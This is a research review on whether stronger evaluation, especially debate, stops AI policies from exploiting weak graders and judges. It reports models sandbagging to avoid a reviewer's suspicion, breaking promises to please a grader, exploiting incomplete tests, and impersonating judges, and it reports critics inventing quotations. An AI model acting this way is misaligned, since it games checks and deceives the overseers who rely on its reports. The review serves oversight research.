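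The type of question matters too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on philosophy questions from a multiple-choice exam. When the user stated an opinion, accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points without personal information and 15 points with it. Personal information made no significant difference to how often eight of the models agreed with a wrong opinion. In the ninth, Mistral Small 3.2, it lowered agreement from 67.8% to 57.2%. The user had already stated her opinion in these tests, and further information about her had little additional effect.

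In these studies, personal information increased sycophancy mainly on questions of advice and opinion. The information may work partly as a cue to be warm and supportive, and a model can follow that cue without predicting what that person would fail to notice. None of these studies trained a model to use the information to win approval, whereas Williams and colleagues did, and their policy learned which users to target.

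### Persuasion and factual accuracy

A model has a direct incentive to use what it knows about people when its task is political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. It compared the effects of larger models, personalised arguments, different prompts and further training, including training specifically for persuasion, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

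Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. The researchers concluded that these methods are likely to matter more than personalisation or larger models. Where the methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

This is evidence against the idea that detailed knowledge of an individual is the main danger, at least in politics. It doesn't show that modelling people is unimportant, because a model can also learn what persuades people in general, and training for persuasion may teach it that.

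The experiments measured how far people changed their minds and how accurate the models' claims were, but not what share of the false claims people accepted. A person can be persuaded by the true claims and disbelieve the false ones. The most effective methods also worked by having models use a lot of information, so accuracy may have fallen because the models ran out of true claims, not because people found false ones more convincing.

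*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The people included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand and could earn bonuses of £1,000. They were still more persuasive after a coaching programme in which the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at key moments.

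The coached experts matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from supplying more information faster, rather than from any special insight into the listener. These results concern only persuasion, which can rest on true or false claims. But they suggest that an evaluator with little time could be at a disadvantage even against a system that knows nothing about her, because it can make claims faster than she can check them.

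### Reasoning about the grader

Some recent models reason in writing about how their work will be scored, usually by an automatic process called a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On tests designed to reveal such reasoning, two versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Rates in ordinary use could be much lower.

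Højmark and colleagues also cite examples from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers without permission handed in an imperfect solution because a perfect score might have made a reviewer suspicious.

Models don't always write down what influences them, so the researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader changed o3's behaviour. They trained two copies of the same version of o3, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

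| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with users' or developers'. Their behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents told them.

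The two copies had the same skill, so their different beliefs caused the difference in behaviour. But the experiment varied what the model believed about its grader, not how accurate those beliefs were. It measured broken promises rather than wrong answers that an evaluator accepted. The later version had also become more capable during training, which might explain part of the growth.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked what a 14-billion-parameter coding model learned about a flawed grader. They rewarded the model for passing an incomplete set of tests, which it could do without solving the problem. During training, they asked it whether given programs were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and how a wrong program could pass.

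The model could judge correctness after about 27 training steps, predict the tests after 47 and explain how to exploit them after 103. It began exploiting them frequently only at around step 164. Its written reasoning left out nearly a third of the exploits it could identify when asked, so counts based on written reasoning may be too low.

Beigi and colleagues then took a version of the model that exploited the tests about 40% of the time and retrained it with a complete set of tests. Exploitation fell to 3%, although the model could still explain the flaws in the old tests almost as well as before. When the flawed tests returned, the model resumed frequent exploitation after 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. Knowing the evaluator's weaknesses did little harm while training rewarded correct work, but it let the model quickly resume exploiting them when the reward changed.

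Finally, the researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that corresponded to its three abilities and suppressed all of them. The exploitation rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems with no evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%. When they instead suppressed a pattern linked to coding success, accuracy fell to 44%.

Beigi and colleagues counted a program as exploiting the tests if it passed most of the incomplete set but almost none of the complete set, so the exploitation rate is very close to the gap. Their result is the most direct support here for the claim that knowledge of an evaluator can widen the gap at a given level of skill, although a set of tests is much simpler than a person. They also suppressed the model's judgement of correctness and its ideas for exploits along with its predictions of the tests, so they can't say how much the predictions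 contributed. The suppression increased ordinary failures too.

### An experiment that would separate knowledge from skill

None of these experiments varied how accurately a policy modelled a human evaluator while keeping its skill fixed. Gao and colleagues unintentionally came close in an experiment that kept the policy the same size and varied the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Training with larger reward models produced higher gold scores.

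If we treat the gold model as a fallible evaluator and the reward models as predictors of her judgments, the result shows that a better model of the evaluator wins more of her approval. It can't show whether the extra approval went to right or wrong answers.

A direct test would use questions with known answers and human evaluators who make some predictable mistakes. Researchers would start every policy from the same model and give each one a different record of past verdicts.

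| Record given to the policy | What the policy could learn |
|---|---|
| Its own evaluator's verdicts | This evaluator's habits and those of people in general |
| Another evaluator's verdicts | The habits of people in general |
| Verdicts shuffled among the answers | Almost nothing about how anyone judges |

Verdicts also contain clues about the right answers, so a policy could get better at the task by reading them. Researchers would include the correct answers in every record to keep this from distorting the comparison. They would also check that the records had made some policies better than others at predicting their evaluator, by asking each policy to predict her verdicts on new answers.

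A policy might predict its evaluator well but not use the predictions. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some models predict another agent's actions well but fail to choose suitable actions in response. Researchers would therefore need to train the policies to use the records. They could reward half of each group for approval and the other half for correctness. If knowledge of the evaluator is dangerous only under pressure for approval, the policies with the most accurate records should show a wider gap than the others when rewarded for approval, but not when rewarded for correctness.

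People who shared the evaluator's known habits but hadn't taken part in training could then judge the answers alongside her. Their verdicts would show whether a policy had learned a mistake they share or one peculiar to her. Researchers would need about 385 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%. Wen and colleagues based each comparison on about 100 questions.

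Researchers could run this experiment with less compute by not training the policy. Instead, one model writes many answers to each question, and a separate predictor chooses the one the evaluator seems most likely to approve. Researchers could make the predictor more accurate by giving it more of her past verdicts. The answers it chooses from would stay the same, so any change in the gap would come from the predictor.

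Suppose the evaluator approves every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones, and every question has some answers she would approve. A predictor that has no information about her chooses at random. A perfect predictor always chooses an answer she will approve, but its predictions don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones she would also approve.

| Constructed case | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
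| Hard questions, random choice | 25% | 15% |
| Hard questions, perfect prediction | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Easy questions, random choice | 75% | 5% |
| Easy questions, perfect prediction | about 94% | about 6% |

On the hard questions, 25% of the answers are correct and another 15% are wrong but acceptable to the evaluator. The perfect predictor chooses only from this 40%, so 15/40 of its choices are wrong but approved. Better prediction both makes the answers more accurate and widens the gap, because it removes the wrong answers the evaluator would have caught. On the easy questions, accuracy rises by almost 19 points and the gap grows by only about one point.

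Real evaluators also reject some correct answers and are surer of some verdicts than others. If they are surest about correct answers, a predictor that selects the answer most certain to be approved could narrow the gap. It would widen the gap further if evaluators are surest when they approve confidently stated wrong answers.

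## Whether stronger evaluation removes the reward for misleading

A policy can exploit its evaluator's blind spots only if she has some. If she catches every error, her false positive rate is zero, so a policy can win her approval only by being correct. Even a perfect model of her would then lead the policy to give correct answers. On this view, the danger comes from the evaluator's weakness relative to the policy, so developers should strengthen her instead of trying to keep the policy from learning about people.

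*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, gives a condition under which stronger evaluation removes the reward for misleading. An overseer rewards an agent for an action *y*. She cares about the action's true value, U(y), but can only base the reward on her estimate of it, B(y). Her estimate is "efficient" relative to the agent if the agent can't predict when it will be too high or too low. Maximising the reward is then the same, from the agent's point of view, as maximising the true value.

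A better model of the overseer can therefore violate the condition even if her judgement stays the same. The article adds that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. For example, a student who copied an essay knows she did, but a much more able teacher may not.

*Scalable oversight* methods help a weaker evaluator judge the work of a stronger system. One is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One model criticises another's answer before a judge decides whether to accept it. This should help the judge if flaws are easier to recognise once pointed out, and if false claims are harder to defend than true ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states explicitly that debate assumes models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

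### Training a policy against a critic

Most experiments on debate have tested whether it helps a judge reach the right verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether training with debate stops a policy from learning to exploit its judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which they trained on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems, which the researchers kept out of training. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

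In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. This setup is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human evaluator.

In the debate version, a critic wrote a short response to the solution before the judge voted. If the solver's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The same model played both parts, with different prompts, and learned from both. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct final answers directly.

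They measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that does no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. If it falls during training, the judge's verdicts are becoming less correlated with whether the solutions are correct.

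| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | What happened with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Correct final answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic, as the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but stayed stable for much longer with one. Compared with the baseline, peak accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher with debate and 4.7 points higher with correct answers, so debate achieved about 45% of the gain from correct answers.

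Kenton and colleagues consider the baseline's later decline more important than the difference between the peaks. Developers who train on tasks without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at that point. The comparison of peaks is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers, and the statistics treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

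Debate changes what a model can gain from knowing the judge's weaknesses. The same model plays both solver and critic, so what it learns about hiding mistakes as a solver could also help it find them as a critic. A solver that hides a mistake then has to get it past both the weaker judge and a critic with the same abilities as the solver.

The researchers also tried telling the solver to give wrong answers. During training, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and went back to solving problems correctly, with or without a critic. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. In the baseline, however, the solver later began to exploit the judge.

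### Why the judge was easier to learn than the mathematics

The baseline policy used crude methods. It inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic, adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Over the same training run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

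These tricks work in much the same way whatever the problem is. Kenton and colleagues saw the effect when they repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. The policy rewarded for correct answers now did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward between old and new problems grew much less for the policy rewarded by the judge. The researchers concluded that a general way of convincing a judge is easier to learn than a general way of solving mathematics problems, because the judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, while each question may need different mathematics.

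If this holds more widely, even a little training on tasks with a weak evaluator could teach a policy tricks that it uses on many other tasks. It would also create an incentive for policies to learn about their evaluator before they learn the task. But the researchers didn't check whether the policy had an internal representation of the judge, and it may simply have repeated phrases that had earned reward.

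### A weaker judge and a longer debate

To weaken the evaluator, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. They kept the policy and the problems the same. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster, which supports the view that the danger depends on how weak the evaluator is relative to the policy.

A critic helped the weakened judge, and letting the solver answer the critic helped it more. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The solver's reply made no difference with the normal judge, which was already performing well.

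The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver used its extra turn to accuse the critic and reply in bold and capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the reply than after reading the critic alone.

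### The critic can exploit the judge too

The critic gains when the judge rejects a solution, even if the solution is correct. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the critic for exceeding the limit. They think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. But a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error that the judge would have understood from a longer critique.

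Asking the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for one side, since developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. This is reasonable up to a point, because a critic that fools the judge makes it reject correct answers, which doesn't increase the share of outputs that are wrong but approved. But if the judge comes to reject almost everything, right and wrong answers earn nearly the same reward, and the solver learns little.

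Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. They kept the solver fixed and used the correct answers to train the critic with two different rewards. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its verdict. A critic can identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, which limits how far a more knowledgeable assistant can strengthen an evaluator.

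The same problem appeared in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. A solver that loses most debates may still lose less often when its answer is correct, so training can continue to favour correct answers even as the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

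Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's policy could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells's team limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for both the solver and the critic to improve. But the studies also used different models, training methods and rules, so problem difficulty may not explain why exploitation grew worse in only one of them.

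### When a critic makes a weak judge more accurate

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied debate without training a model. The group generated many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then used the judge's scores to select among them. On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone produced answers that won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect.

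Selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' early runs, in which a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic. But choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts much less pressure on the critic than a long training run, in which the solver has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 problems.

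Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model agreed or disagreed with the answer. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict to see how often it checked the answer for itself.

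| Stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Not significant | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Not significant | 67%, 53% |

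In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of checking it. With a simpler prompt, the improvement in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

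Where debate helped, it reduced the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. For a policy that is wrong 40% of the time, a 10-point reduction would shrink the gap by 4 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts.

With only five pairings, it is hard to separate these conditions from general ability. The researchers' later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), describes the condition as a minimum level of ability the judge has to reach. They also didn't train any policies, so their results show how much a critic helps before a policy has adapted to it.

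Critics may not keep up as policies improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. They also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. This suggests that developers would have to keep strengthening the evaluator to maintain the same level of oversight.

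### Debate with human judges

AI judges may not make the same mistakes as people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

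Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is good evidence that an opposing argument helps people who start out wrong, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% they could have reached by guessing. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

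Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. Developers who want to replace human judges with AI ones therefore can't assume that the same procedure will help both.

An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

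In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters didn't know what the judge believed. This matters because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models allowed to choose a side tended to pick the one that suited a description of the judge, even when it conflicted with their own prior beliefs. If both debaters did this, nobody would argue for the answer the judge was inclined to reject. Assigning sides prevents this, but one debater may then have to defend a position it considers false. The study also found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which should favor the correct answer when their beliefs are right.

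Debate also leaves people vulnerable to rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and decided who was guilty. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four tactics: emphasising information that came up early, arguing at greater length, committing logical fallacies or using professional-sounding jargon.

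The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although participants earned a bonus for identifying the culprit. Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Because the tactics helped whichever side used them, they could make verdicts either more or less accurate. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when both sides use them, and the effects might then partly cancel out.

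The researchers had six language models judge each manipulated debate and kept it only if the manipulation changed at least one model's verdict towards the intended side and none away from it. The models served as a rough stand-in for human judges, and the debates that swayed them also swayed people. The researchers didn't test the rejected debates on people, so the study can't show how much this selection added to the effect. But it shows that a developer, or a policy, could use AI judges to look for arguments that work on human ones.

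### Deferring to a system that knows more

Evaluators often know that a system is usually right, and this can make them worse at noticing when it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. They first estimated which of two answers was correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

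Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as evidence for it. But in the specialised fields the researchers had chosen, non-experts were likely to find nothing whether or not the answer was right, because contrary evidence was hard for them to recognise.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Their final answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, so the guidance gave no overall benefit. Experts who looked at the cases where GPT-4 was wrong thought that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

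GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have done about as well by accepting all its answers. Their judgement had some value, because they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones. But if an evaluator always defers, the gap equals the system's error rate, here 25%, and a policy trained on her approval would gain nothing by becoming more accurate. If people defer more to systems with a better record, the false positive rate could also rise as systems improve, even without any attempt to mislead.

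Deference can also make oversight look more effective than it is. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from a test of factual knowledge and found that people did best when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would improve the combined score even if people caught only the mistakes they could already have corrected. However, harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

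The debates in the three human studies above gave people arguments for both sides, whereas nobody argued against GPT-4's answer in Recchia's experiment with freelancers. Recchia and colleagues accept that debate over several turns might do better, but they know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than just showing them the answer a frontier model had chosen for itself. Many studies compare debate with an adviser assigned to argue for a wrong answer half the time, and deferring to such an adviser works less well than deferring to a system that is usually right.

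### Rewards from automatic checks

When a program can check the answer, developers can avoid persuadable evaluators by using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this method gave the highest accuracy, and the policy could gain nothing by impersonating the judge because the check covered only its final answer. An incomplete check can still be exploitable, as it was for Beigi and colleagues' coding model.

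Checking the final answer also doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess or from mistakes that cancel out. Many tasks have no answer to check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the examples of writing quality, open-ended research and whether code will be easy to maintain. Even in programming, tests can't establish that an agent respected what the user wanted. Human evaluators can't easily judge these things themselves, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

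Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use today's AI systems to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. But they hypothesise that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to the process to prevent it. If they are right, strengthening the evaluator once would only delay exploitation, and the critic would have to keep finding new flaws as the policy learned to hide the old ones.

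Mathematics suits such a critic because the critic can point to a wrong step, which a judge can often check without solving the whole problem. In a dispute about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have to choose between two plausible arguments. For tasks like these, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which is kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. This would reveal when the policy was exploiting weaknesses that only the smaller judge has, but not when it was exploiting mistakes that both judges make.
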